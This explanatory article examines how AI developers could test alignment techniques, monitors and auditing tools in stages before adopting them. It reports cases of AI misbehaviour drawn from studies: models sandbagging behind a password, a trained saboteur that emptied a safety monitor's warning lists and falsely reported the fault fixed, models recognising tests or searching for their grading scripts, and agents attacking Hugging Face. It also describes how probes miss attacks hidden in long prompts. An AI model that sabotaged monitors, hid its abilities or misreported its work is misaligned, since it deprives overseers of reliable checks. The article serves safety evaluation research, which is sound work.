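# Staged testing of alignment and monitoring tools before AI developers adopt them

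## Safety tools and what it means to test them

Companies that develop large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, try to keep those models from causing harm, such as helping someone break into a computer network or misleading a user. A safety tool is any method or system that a developer could adopt to make a model safer or to detect its misbehaviour. Before adopting one, the developer needs to know whether it works on the developer's own model and on real users' requests, and whether the price is affordable. A candidate is a tool still under test that the developer has not yet adopted.

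### Three families of tool

Alignment techniques are training methods that change how a model behaves. Monitors check a model's inputs, outputs, reasoning or internal activity while it is in use and flag problems. Auditing tools help an investigator search a model for hidden or unintended behaviour. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind combines such methods. In this approach, training is the first line of defence against a model that acts against its developer's intent, and monitoring is part of a second line in case the training fails.

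One simple alignment technique targets sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. The developer has the model answer a set of questions while adjusting its internal activity away from sycophantic patterns, which makes the answers less sycophantic than usual. The developer then trains the model on these answers so that it gives similar ones without the adjustment. In *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* (August 2026), Anthropic had AI agents work on sycophancy, and 98% of the methods they proposed involved training a model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

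For a monitor, take the one that Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe. Google DeepMind wanted to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Its researchers used a probe, a small classifier that learns from a model's internal activations, which are the lists of numbers a model computes for every token (a word or part of a word) that it processes. The simplest kind of probe multiplies the activations of each token, x, by a fixed set of learned weights, w, and averages the results over all n tokens of the prompt:

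score = (w·x₁ + w·x₂ + … + w·xₙ) / n

If the score is above a set level, the system can intervene before the model answers. Google now runs more elaborate probes in the public versions of Gemini.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) presents an auditing tool that makes a model write the user's next message instead of its own reply. One test model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. An investigator who only chats with the model will rarely notice this. When the tool had the model write the user's side of the conversation, the invented users claimed to work at Anthropic. This led the investigator, an AI agent, to check how the model treated people from different companies. With the tool, the agent identified the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 attempts, depending on the method used to implant it.

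AI companies' own research teams build many of these tools. According to Anthropic's *Alignment* page, one team develops training methods and datasets for Claude, the company's model. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside models, works on monitors that read activations. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that evaluating and deploying these monitors has become more urgent because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down.

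The people who operate a tool are often not the people who built it. Alignment techniques go to the staff who run training, and monitors go to the deployment team, which runs models in service. Auditing tools go to investigators, who may be employees, AI agents or outsiders. The outsiders include the four organisations that began assessments inside OpenAI in November 2026, which Zvi Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. More such operators will follow, because six companies have agreed with the White House to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety by the end of December 2026, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

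### Testing a tool and testing a model

Developers already test their models a good deal. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists fixed sets of test tasks, observation of models in production, and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour. These methods are meant to establish how far people can trust the model, whereas a test of a safety tool uses the model to find out how well the tool works. If a monitor flags nothing for a week, that could mean that nobody misused the model or that the monitor missed every case.

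Alignment techniques raise the same difficulty. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 0%, but the model had also become much better at recognising tests. After researchers partly suppressed that recognition, the rate rose to roughly 8%, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team recounts in *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* (2025). Anyone who had credited the 0% to a new training method would have overestimated how well the method worked.

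A tester needs cases whose right answer is known beforehand. For their monitor, Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity experts select prompts and label them as attacks or as harmless. For auditing tools, Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 model organisms, which are models with a deliberately implanted flaw. The known answers can still be wrong, and Kramár and colleagues suspect that labelling errors explain some of the misses they measured. A test can also measure something that isn't useful to know. Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into features that a person can interpret. It judged progress largely by how accurately those features reproduced the original activations, and in hindsight the team thinks it learned little from this. It had expected classifiers built on the features to handle unfamiliar data better,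 but when it tested them, they mostly did not.

A tester also needs a baseline, the result without the tool. The investigator agent in *AuditBench* found the hidden behaviour in 35.5% of runs when it could only chat with the model, and in 34.5% to 35.0% of runs when it had any one of three simple tools for drawing unusual text out of the model. These tools added nothing, but their success rates alone could have made them look useful. Another tool, which adjusts the model's activations to make it more honest, lowered the success rate to 22.3%. The adjusted models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted effort investigating them.

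Safety tools can also make a model more expensive to run or less useful. Using a second language model to check every conversation can double the cost of running the service if the checker is about as capable as the model it monitors. A probe is far cheaper because it reads activations the model already computes. An alignment technique may make a model safer but less useful, for example by making it refuse more requests. In its August 2026 experiment, Anthropic discarded methods that damaged a model's general abilities, but it checked only a limited set of abilities and acknowledges that others may have declined.

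### Counting errors

The basic measures are easiest to see with a monitor. In this invented example, the monitor has checked 10,100 conversations, of which 100 are harmful.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 90 (true positives) | 10 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Harmless | 200 (false positives) | 9,800 (true negatives) | 10,000 |

The false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that the tool misses, here 10 out of 100, or 10%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags, here 200 out of 10,000, or 2%. Even with these low error rates, only 90 of the 290 flags are right, so a reviewer who opens a flagged conversation will usually find nothing wrong. If harmful conversations were a hundred times rarer and the error rates stayed the same, only about one flag in 220 would be right.

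The threshold is the score above which the monitor flags a conversation. Raising it reduces false positives but increases false negatives. A higher threshold might flag 70 of the harmful conversations and 20 of the harmless ones, for a false negative rate of 30% and a false positive rate of 0.2%. The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Kramár and colleagues gave each kind of error a weight and picked the threshold with the lowest weighted average. A false positive on ordinary traffic had a weight of 50, a missed attack 5, and a false positive on a harmless question about security 2.

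The researchers chose the threshold on different prompts from those they used for the final score. Held-out cases are test cases kept away from anyone who builds or tunes the tool, and the same paper shows why they matter. The researchers trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on a separate set of tuning prompts. Another version would often have done much better on the final test, but picking it would have improved the published figure only because they had already seen the test results. Sheshadri and colleagues set aside 12 of their models for developing tools, but this is a weaker safeguard than it sounds because their reported results also include runs on those 12.

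Distribution shift is a difference between the data a tool was built on and the data it is used on. The simple averaging probe missed 13.69% of short attack prompts, but it missed 99.13% of attacks when the researchers buried them in very long prompts full of computer code. This follows from the formula above, in which a harmful request of 100 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 contributes about one nine-thousandth of the average. The probe's overall weighted error was still only 6.18%, because the weights favour monitors that rarely raise false alarms. A single summary score can therefore hide a near-total failure on one kind of input. Looking at misses alone can also mislead, since another probe in the comparison missed none of the long attacks but wrongly flagged 82.14% of harmless long prompts.

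These measures apply less directly to the other families. An auditing tool produces a false negative when the investigator misses a real flaw and a false positive when the investigator reports one that does not exist. *AuditBench* mostly measures false negatives, because its agent can make ten guesses and succeeds if any of them is right. Alignment techniques don't flag anything, so testers compare how often the model misbehaves before and after training. The closest thing to a false positive is a harmless request that the model refuses only after training.

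### How the industry describes its assessments

The fullest account from the companies themselves is *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The paper uses "mitigations" to mean measures that protect against severe harms, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Alignment techniques and monitors are two of its five types; the others include filtering dangerous material out of training data and restricting who may use a model. Auditing tools are not a separate type.

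The Forum describes testing safeguards one at a time and then together. For a single classifier, developers may measure recall, the share of harmful cases it catches (90% in the table above), and precision, the share of its flags that are correct (31%). Testing one safeguard alone makes a weakness easier to locate, while testing the whole set can expose failures that arise only when the parts interact. The Forum warns that results may depend heavily on how closely the test resembles real use, including limits on speed and on the number of requests. Many developers therefore give their testers at least as much access as they expect an attacker to have, so that the estimate is conservative. Some have also begun to estimate the remaining risk relative to a baseline with no safeguards.

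The Frontier Model Forum's text has gaps as a guide to adopting new tools. It places these assessments after a developer has already paid for a safeguard and put it in place, and it sets no error rate that a safeguard must meet. Much of it describes what developers "may" do, so a reader cannot tell how common those practices are. The Forum acknowledges that the field lacks reliable ways to assess how well alignment techniques work. It does point out that developers generally have to retrain a probe for each new version of the model, a recurring expense that a research paper can easily leave out.

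### Why good results fail to carry over

A published result can be correct and still mislead a developer who wants to use the tool. This can happen in at least six ways, and testing is done in stages because no single experiment covers them all.

- The model is different: in Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a training method that closed 97% of the performance gap between a weak and a stronger small model brought no statistically significant improvement on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4.
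- The data are different: the second-best method from that experiment, developed on chat tasks, also worked on mathematics but made results on coding worse.
- Someone has tuned the tool on the test: people who keep adjusting and rerunning the same cases end up selecting for whatever passes them, a danger that Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* describes for repeated audits of a model in training.
- The baseline is weak: Anthropic's AI agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception against 20% for human researchers, but the humans had no chance to revise their proposals after seeing results.
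- Nobody has counted the cost: Kramár and colleagues got one of their lowest error rates by training a probe directly on very long prompts, which made training 22 times as expensive.
- The operator cannot use the tool: Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent a tool that has the model continue raw text, and in two thirds of the runs the agent never called it.

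## The stages of testing and the question each one answers

These six failures appear under different conditions. A weak baseline becomes obvious as soon as someone compares the tool with a stronger baseline, but staff may not discover that they cannot operate a tool until they try. However, no developer or public body appears to have published an agreed sequence of tests for deciding whether to adopt a safety tool.

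The closest a public body has come to setting out such stages is the five-step process in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). A developer states what its safeguards must prevent, lists the safeguards it plans to use, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular reassessment, and then decides whether the evidence and the plan are good enough. The process covers only safeguards against misuse, and it takes the developer's choice of safeguards as given, so it doesn't help anyone choose between candidates. There is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards against biological misuse work or how they compare, according to GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*. The Frontier Model Forum describes best practices for implementing controls in different settings as work still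 under way.

Engineers in neighbouring fields have a usual order for testing new systems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to systems that learn from rewards, recommends offline tests, stress tests in a simulator, replay of recorded data, a period in which the new system only logs what it would have done, a limited release, and finally full deployment. The five stages below combine published practices like these, and no developer has committed to following them.

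### Five stages

| Stage | What goes in | What testers measure | What stops the candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on shared cases | The tool and cases with known answers, some of them held out | Error rates, or how often a model misbehaves before and after training | It does no better than the baseline, or it fails on held-out cases it needs to handle |
| Side-by-side comparison | Several tools, including the one in use, with the same model, cases and budget | Differences in errors, cost and damage to the model's abilities | A cheaper or existing tool does as well |
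| Trials on real traffic without effect on users | The tool and real conversations | False alarms, running cost and speed | More flags than reviewers can handle, or too high a cost |
| Limited live use | The tool, with power to act on a small share of traffic | What staff and users do as a result, and whether the tool's verdicts take effect | Harm to users, or faults that staff cannot quickly fix |
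| Full adoption with repeated testing | All traffic and every new version of the model | Changes in error rates and cost over time | Results fall below the level set at adoption, and the tool returns to an earlier stage |

Offline tests show whether the tool works at all. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) follows one monitor from offline tests to live use. Wu, an independent researcher, runs a system of AI agents that had sometimes turned an internal error into fluent but false text. In one case, it wrote an analysis of a "platform crisis" from an error page. The monitor applies five fixed rules to the system's output and asks a language model for a second opinion only if a rule flags a problem. Offline, the rules caught all six past failures in the test set and flagged none of four sound outputs. They missed all four held-out failures, which no rule covered. The percentages mean little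 with so few cases, but the misses showed that the rules could recheck for known problems and could not be trusted to find new ones.

Wu also checked the test itself by switching off the rule that had caught each past failure and confirming that the failure was no longer caught. This matters because a broken check can look like a successful one. The same system had once run 67 checks for months that did nothing. For alignment techniques, Shah and colleagues recommend stress tests that search for cases where a proposal fails, for instance by checking whether a model still deceives people after training meant to stop it.

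A tool can pass offline tests and still add nothing to what the developer already has. A side-by-side comparison catches this if it includes the person or AI agent who will operate the tool. Sheshadri and colleagues found that auditing tools that did well when tested alone often failed to make their investigator agent more successful.

Real traffic contains harmless material that nobody thought to include in the test set. On the first day that Wu's monitor ran on real output, a rule against repetitive filler flagged the star ratings that about ten sources legitimately repeat, a false alarm that would have recurred every day. Wu fixed the rule within hours, and the monitor then raised no alarms for 26 days. Missed cases are much harder to measure than false alarms in a trial of this kind, because nobody knows the right answer for most real conversations.

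The table fits monitors best. A developer can try an alignment technique on real traffic by having the newly trained model generate new answers to past conversations, without sending the answers to anyone. An auditing tool needs a real model with no planted flaws, and investigators can check its findings by hand before the findings influence a release.

Limited live use is the first stage at which a tool's verdicts are meant to have consequences, so it is the first that can reveal that they have none. When Wu switched the monitor on, its reports stated that it now affected the system's quality scores. The scores had not changed, because the program added the monitor's verdicts to its list only after it had finished preparing the material for scoring. An audit found the fault that day. Live use also tests whether a tool works in its actual surroundings. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence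 evaluation* recounts how an AI system for detecting eye disease matched specialists on past images but failed in Thailand, where poor lighting and slow internet connections caused it to reject images or time out, disrupting the nurses' work.

After full adoption, the danger is that a tool gradually becomes less reliable. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) describes how a safety classifier's criteria for what to flag stay fixed at training time while users change their habits and attackers adapt. The surrounding software changes too. Wu's monitor relied on a list of error labels, but other programs had begun to use labels not on the list, so if those programs had all failed on the same day, the monitor would have recorded no serious problems.

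A stage can stop a candidate only if someone has decided beforehand what counts as failure. Wu wrote down three conditions before looking at the 26 days of data: no recurring false alarm left unfixed, a sustainable cost, and either one confirmed catch or a period without alarms. The last condition is weak, because a monitor that cannot raise an alarm would also meet it. Wu applied a stricter rule in live use. The monitor flagged nothing in its first 12 recorded days, and Wu reported its precision as undefined instead of claiming it had made no mistakes.

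### Clinical trials and readiness levels

The idea of giving each stage its own question comes largely from medicine. *Understanding the Phases of Clinical Trials*, from CIRM, California's stem cell research agency, explains that Phase 1 tests whether a treatment is safe, usually in 20 to 80 people. Phase 2 looks for signs that it works, often in hundreds of patients, and Phase 3 compares it with current treatments, sometimes in thousands. Phase 4 follows patients after the treatment is on the market. Between 60% and 70% of treatments pass the first phase, 30% to 40% pass the second and almost half pass the third. Multiplied together, these rates mean that only about one treatment in ten gets from the first human trial to an application for approval.

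Several researchers have proposed putting medical AI through similar phases. *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (Park, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) sets out one such plan. The physician Jacqueline You and four co-authors proposed a more recent one, which *Safe And Scalable AI Deployment For Clinical Trials* (Anbil and Khot, 2026) describes in detail. In Phase 1 of this plan, the hospital tests the system on old records or lets it make predictions that clinicians and patients never see. In Phase 2, the system works on live data, mostly in the background, while the hospital decides who would act on its output and sets limits for its performance. Phase 3 compares the system with standard care across several departments or sites. In Phase 4, the hospital watches for falling performance and may withdraw the system.

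This is close to the five stages above, except that the comparison with existing practice comes later. Hospitals have little choice, because they cannot test a treatment, its rival and neither treatment on the same patient at the same time. But any number of monitors can score the same recorded conversation, so a developer can compare them early and with few resources.

The other model is the scale of technology readiness levels, which NASA introduced and other agencies now use. NOAA Fisheries' *Assessing Technology Readiness* describes nine levels. Level 1 is basic research. By level 4 the technology works in a laboratory, and at level 7 a prototype works in conditions close to real use. At level 8 the finished system works for its users, and its training and documentation are complete. Level 9 is routine use.

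Readiness on this scale always refers to one application. Radar is at level 9 for preventing collisions between ships but at level 2 or 3 for preventing collisions with whales. Similarly, a monitor that is ready for short chats may be far from ready for coding agents that work for hours.

*RAIL* (2026) describes a version of the scale that engineers have adapted for machine learning. This version adds formal reviews between levels and "switchbacks", which return a technology to an earlier level when something has changed. The paper also reports on interviews with defence experts who considered the original scale ineffective for AI. The interviewers proposed that a system also be required to meet minimum standards in areas such as alignment, governance and the readiness of its human users before it moves up a level.

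### Where the analogies fail

A drug and human biology stay the same throughout a trial, but AI developers replace their models every few months. In *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems*, Rosenthal, Beecy and Sabuncu (2025) argue that trials which freeze a model before deployment suit language models badly, because these models can keep learning from new data, their results depend on the people and software around them, and a hospital may soon run many models that affect one another. They propose testing the models, people and software together as one system and continuing to measure it as it changes. They point out that some drug trials already work in a similar way, using early results to decide which treatment the next patients receive.

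A safety tool may stay the same while the model it works on is regularly replaced, so earlier test results may no longer apply. One practical answer is to use switchbacks, in which the tool returns to offline tests with each new model and repeats the later stages only if the results have changed. Another is to evaluate the process that produces models instead of each model separately, as a speaker from OpenAI suggests in *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*. Someone testing an alignment technique could apply it to several models and count how often the training goes wrong. The result would still apply to the next model only to the extent that the developer trains it in a similar way.

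The second difference is that a model may recognise the test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Drug trials avoid a similar problem by hiding from patients whether they are getting the drug or a placebo. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained models not to scheme (secretly pursue unintended goals). The models then showed less covert behaviour but more awareness of their situation. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) notes that part of the apparent gain in safety may therefore come from models recognising the test.

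It is unclear how much suspecting a test changes models' behaviour in general. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots. On hazardous tasks, one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24% of the runs in which its written reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the other runs. The two groups of runs may have differed in other ways, and the study found that suspicion had no systematic effect on outcomes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to have recognised the evaluation.

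Safety tools are harder to test if a model behaves even slightly better during tests. A monitor, for example, has nothing to catch if the model behaves well whenever someone is measuring the monitor. Trials on real traffic help because real users wrote the requests, which is one reason to run them even after good offline results.

### Does staging delay useful tools too much?

A good monitor protects nobody while it is being tested, and the tests can take longer than the developer is willing to wait. METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, warns that in-depth studies often do not fit into commercial release cycles. One of its researchers drew this lesson from a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work, which ran over a summer and was written up the following February. Medical AI has also been adopted slowly. Rosenthal and colleagues cite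 a count of only 86 randomised trials of machine learning worldwide by 2024, although they attribute the slow adoption to many causes besides testing.

A simple formula shows when a stage is worth the wait:

p·d·L > c + (1−p)·b·t

In this formula, p is the chance that the tool is bad, d is the chance that the stage catches a bad tool, and L is the loss from adopting a bad tool, including any harm that goes unnoticed because staff trust it. The left side is the expected loss that the stage prevents. On the right, c is the cost of running the stage, b is the weekly benefit of a good tool, and t is the delay in weeks. All costs and benefits must be in the same unit.

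Suppose that p is 0.5, d is 0.6, L is 10, c is 1 and b is 0.5. The loss from adopting a bad tool equals 20 weeks of a good tool's benefit. A stage prevents an expected loss of 0.5 × 0.6 × 10 = 3. Running it for two weeks causes an expected loss of 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 = 1.5, so it is worth running. Running it for ten weeks causes an expected loss of 3.5, which is more than it prevents. The stage is worth running only if it lasts less than eight weeks.

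These numbers are invented, and the answer depends heavily on p. If safety tools failed as often as new medical treatments do, p would be about 0.9, and the ten-week stage would prevent a loss of 5.4 while causing a loss of 1.5. Nobody appears to have published a failure rate for safety tools, so developers have to guess p.

The value of p also changes from one stage to the next. If the two-week stage passes every good tool and 40% of bad ones, a tool that has passed has only a two-in-seven chance of being bad. A second stage with the same cost, length and power to detect bad tools would then only break even, at about 1.7 on each side. In practice, repeating the same test would do worse, because the remaining bad tools are the ones it failed to detect. This is a good reason to test for something new in each stage.

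The formula leaves out good tools that a stage wrongly rejects. If a good tool would have stayed in use for another 50 weeks, rejecting it loses a benefit of 25. A one-in-ten chance of that mistake adds 0.5 × 0.1 × 25 = 1.25 to the loss from the two-week stage. The total is then 2.75, and the stage is barely worthwhile. Very strict criteria can therefore make even quick tests do more harm than good.

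Developers can reduce the delay by letting stages overlap. A monitor can score real conversations while testers are still writing cases for the offline comparison, since neither activity affects users. This costs more, because the developer pays for trials of some tools that the offline tests would have ruled out.

In provisional adoption, the developer uses the tool while testing continues, with a date for review and a quick way to switch it off. Wu leaned towards adoption because a single setting could return the monitor to watching without acting, and because caution had previously kept useful safeguards stuck in trials. Being able to reverse the decision easily lowers L, but how much depends on what the tool can do before it is switched off. *Artificial Intelligence for Automated Recognition of Hepatocystic Anatomy During Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, an article on AI for gallbladder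 surgery, argues that the evidence should be stronger the closer a system's output comes to an irreversible action. By that standard, a monitor that only sends conversations to a reviewer can be adopted on fairly limited evidence. A monitor that locks users out of their accounts needs stronger evidence, as does an alignment technique, which a developer can undo only by going back to an earlier version of the model.

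### Tools must be ready before staff use the model

Staged testing assumes that there is time to test before the danger begins. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that developers were wrong to treat public release as the deadline. Testing before release makes sense for cars and toys, because most of the risk falls on the customer, but a powerful AI model can do harm while it is still inside the company. Someone may steal it, or an employee may misuse it. The model may also act on goals that nobody intended, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers, and this could happen even during training.

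METR wanted developers to keep testing before release, which it considers probably necessary. It also asked them to test for dangerous capabilities before wide internal use at the latest, monitor that use better, and tell the public more about how they manage the risks.

Later evidence supports the concern. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, notes that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before release, and that Anthropic had Claude Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before announcing it. In July 2026, roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in an incident that began with a hacking evaluation, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

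METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined the use of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that these agents could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running without anyone's knowledge or permission), but not one that would be hard to shut down. The companies could withdraw from the study without explanation and remove confidential details, so the finding depends partly on what they chose to share.

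Monitors for coding agents and training against deception therefore have to work by the first day of internal use, when employees give the model access to the company's own systems. This deadline does not apply to every risk on METR's list, since protection against theft is mainly a matter of computer security. A developer that waits for the finished model before it starts testing these safety tools will be too late. It has to take candidate tools through the stages on its current model, where employees' use can supply real traffic, and then repeat the most important checks on the new model.

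Developers can have very little time for those last checks. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic for the first time held a new model back from its internal coding agents for 24 hours, while staff ran about a dozen assessments in parallel. In one, the model responded to a week's worth of real prompts from internal coding work. The assessments found no reason to withhold the model, but they missed the most worrying behaviour Anthropic eventually saw, which was discovered only once employees were using the model under monitoring.

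## Shared test cases and how they stay valid

A developer with one day to recheck its safety tools on a new model has no time to write tests, so it needs existing test cases with known answers. If other developers use the same cases, it can compare its results with theirs.

Such cases also let a tool fail without doing harm. Developers can measure how good a monitor is without waiting for a model to sabotage a real project. Aerospace engineers cannot launch a rocket every time they want to test a part, so they put the part in a pressure chamber or shake it on a rig. For safety tools, the equivalent is a problem that resembles the real one but is easy to grade. Suppose a developer wants to know whether its training will keep a model honest on questions that no human can check. It can train the model on questions a ten-year-old can answer and then test it on questions that only a specialist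 can. The developer learns little if the resemblance is superficial, so testers need many kinds of cases.

### Where the known answers come from

Researchers know which flaw a model organism has because they implanted it. They usually take an ordinary model and train it further on examples of the flaw or on documents that describe it. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) trained one model to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis too readily in women. They measured how often it made that diagnosis when the patient was a woman, and how often it did so when they removed this detail from the same case. In a good organism, the first rate is high and the second is low. A model organism cannot show how a flaw looks when it develops by itself during ordinary training.

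Expert labels, like those Kramár and colleagues used for their cyberattack monitor, cover a wider variety of material, both harmful and harmless. But experts can only label what they recognise, and they sometimes disagree. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, show how to measure disagreement. They had two trained coders score 11 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) on eight features, and the coders agreed on 92% of the scores. Some of that agreement was luck, which a statistic called Cohen's kappa removes:

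κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The coders' kappa was 0.85, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 47% of the scores. On one feature, kappa was only 0.58, because the coders struggled to tell whether a benchmark was designed to measure it or did so only incidentally. If experts disagree that much about a set of cases, a small difference between two tools on those cases means little.

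A past incident has the advantage that the failure really happened. But incidents are rare, and a tool that catches old failures may miss new ones, as Wu's monitor did. A case built around one model's failure may also suit only that model. Anthropic warns of this problem in test scenarios it found by searching for interesting failures. The scenarios often contain details tailored to the models used in the search, so a different model may do better only because nobody has looked for the version of the scenario that would make it fail.

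### How implanting a flaw distorts the test

Training a flaw into a model can damage it in other ways. Wang and colleagues compared two such models that each showed their implanted behaviour about 71% of the time. One could still hold a normal conversation, while the other repeated itself endlessly.

Wang and colleagues also examined 80 organisms that other researchers had made by training a model to imitate sample answers. The organisms' conversation quality had fallen to 85.7% of the original model's. Their written reasoning scored 46.7% on a scale where 100% means a judge cannot distinguish it from the original model's. Retraining the organisms with pairs of preferred and rejected answers instead improved both scores significantly.

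This damage affects how well the tools appear to work. The logit lens, an auditing tool, translates a model's intermediate activations into the words they point towards. Across 19 small organisms, it worked better on those that had kept more general knowledge (correlation 0.76). The sample is small, but the result suggests that damaged organisms make this tool look worse than it is.

Other tools may look better in tests than they would in practice. The 33 model organisms in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) carried traces of their training that a simple comparison with the original model could reveal. A developer looking for an accidental flaw might find no such traces.

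TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence community, had a similar problem. Its test team made 19,264 models, about half of which had a trojan, a hidden trigger that causes a specific misbehaviour. Outside teams built detectors to tell which models had one. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues write in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) that the detectors often flagged models that were merely inaccurate. When the test team began adding trojans to existing models instead of training each model from scratch, the weights hardly changed, which made detection easier for some methods. At least one detector also did well by searching for simple triggers, because most triggers in the collection were simple.

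Wang and colleagues reduce the damage by blending the flawed model back into the original:

new weights = (1 − q) × original weights + q × flawed weights

Setting q = 1 gives the flawed model, and q = 0 gives the original. An intermediate value can keep the flaw while restoring much of the model's normal behaviour. People who share organisms could also publish measurements of the damage, but few do. According to Wang and colleagues, none of 11 earlier projects fully reported whether their organisms could still converse normally.

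### Games with human investigators

In an auditing game, a red team prepares models and a blue team tries to find their flaws without knowing what the red team did. Marks and colleagues (2025) ran such a game at Anthropic with a single model that had a hidden objective, and three of four blue teams found the objective. Critics noted that the teams had used sparse autoencoders, one of the main tools, largely to search the training data for incriminating text, and an outside investigator might not have that data. The game also included no harmless model, so it could not test whether the teams would wrongly accuse one.

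Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the task harder in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Sandbagging means that a model conceals its true abilities during tests. The red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged unless the prompt contained a password. Each of these two had to score at least ten percentage points higher with the password on at least one task, to prove that it still had the ability. One of them, Cedar, imitated the answers of a much smaller model.

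The other three models were harmless but looked suspicious. One occasionally switched languages and another overused double negatives. The third was a small model that the red team had padded with layers that did nothing, so that it seemed to be a large model performing badly.

The blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply probes. It judged only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and recommended releasing only Cedar. The team had relied mainly on black-box methods, which use only what a model writes. These had mostly worked in a trial game in which the red team made little effort to win.

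In a second phase, the blue team had 80 more hours and could train the models. It judged two of the five correctly. Training on a single correct answer restored the full abilities of both sandbagging models, although the team ran out of time to try this on the task where the second one sandbagged. The same training also improved some of the harmless models, so improvement did not prove sandbagging. Flaws that arise by accident may be easier to find than ones a red team has worked to hide. The study had only ten models across both games and one blue team, so it cannot give reliable error rates for any tool.

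The same people cannot repeat the game with the same models, because they now know which ones had flaws and how the red team hid them. Taylor and colleagues tried several more tools after the answers were revealed, and some looked promising, but they consider this weak evidence that the blue team could have won. A fair comparison of two tools needs new investigators or new models for each test, and the final game alone allowed the blue team 240 hours of work. AI agents are easier to reuse because each run can start with no memory of the last, so Sheshadri and colleagues could repeat every audit 16 times.

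*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a game Anthropic used to test its own procedure for auditing models before release. The researchers started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had knowledge of the company's internal systems. They instructed it to sabotage Anthropic's work, recorded its responses, removed the instruction from the transcripts and trained new models on them. This produced three saboteurs, and the researchers added two harmless models. When an engineer asked one saboteur to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, it emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs and reported the problem as fixed.

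An automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with each model or set of models under the usual audit settings. Bowman, who has a similar role in the company's real audits, then had two hours to study the results. He correctly judged which of the five models were saboteurs, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the others. Coin tosses would get all five right once in 32 attempts, so luck is unlikely to explain the result, but five models are too few to estimate how often the audit fails.

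The agent's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual conversations, but this evidence did not show in the averages, partly because the harmless models also misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. Bowman found the evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores.

The test was easy in one important respect, because nobody had trained the sabotaging models to avoid detection. Treutlein and colleagues expect models to be much harder to catch if their sabotage looks accidental or if they behave well whenever they detect an audit.

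### How good cases go bad

Repeated tuning makes a set of cases less informative even if nobody cheats. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a monitor on 25 attacks, and each version would catch half of all possible attacks. If their errors are independent, the best of the 20 will on average catch about 69% of the test attacks by luck. With 400 attacks, the best would catch about 55%. A larger set therefore stays informative through more rounds of tuning. On a fresh set, the winning version would on average catch about half the attacks, the same as the others.

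Tuning does not always do visible harm. In a TrojAI round from February 2021, the accuracy of 14 detectors hardly depended on which part of the data a model came from. However, the analysis included only detectors that had scored well enough, which may have excluded those that had adapted too closely to the public data.

Test cases also leak into the training data for new models. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, the speaker describes a model that often said it remembered tasks it had seen before and regularly searched its files for the script that would grade it. Leaks can also make a tool built on a language model look better than it is. If the *AuditBench* paper was in its training data, an investigator agent could name the flaws in the benchmark's test models from memory, without any help from the auditing tool under test.

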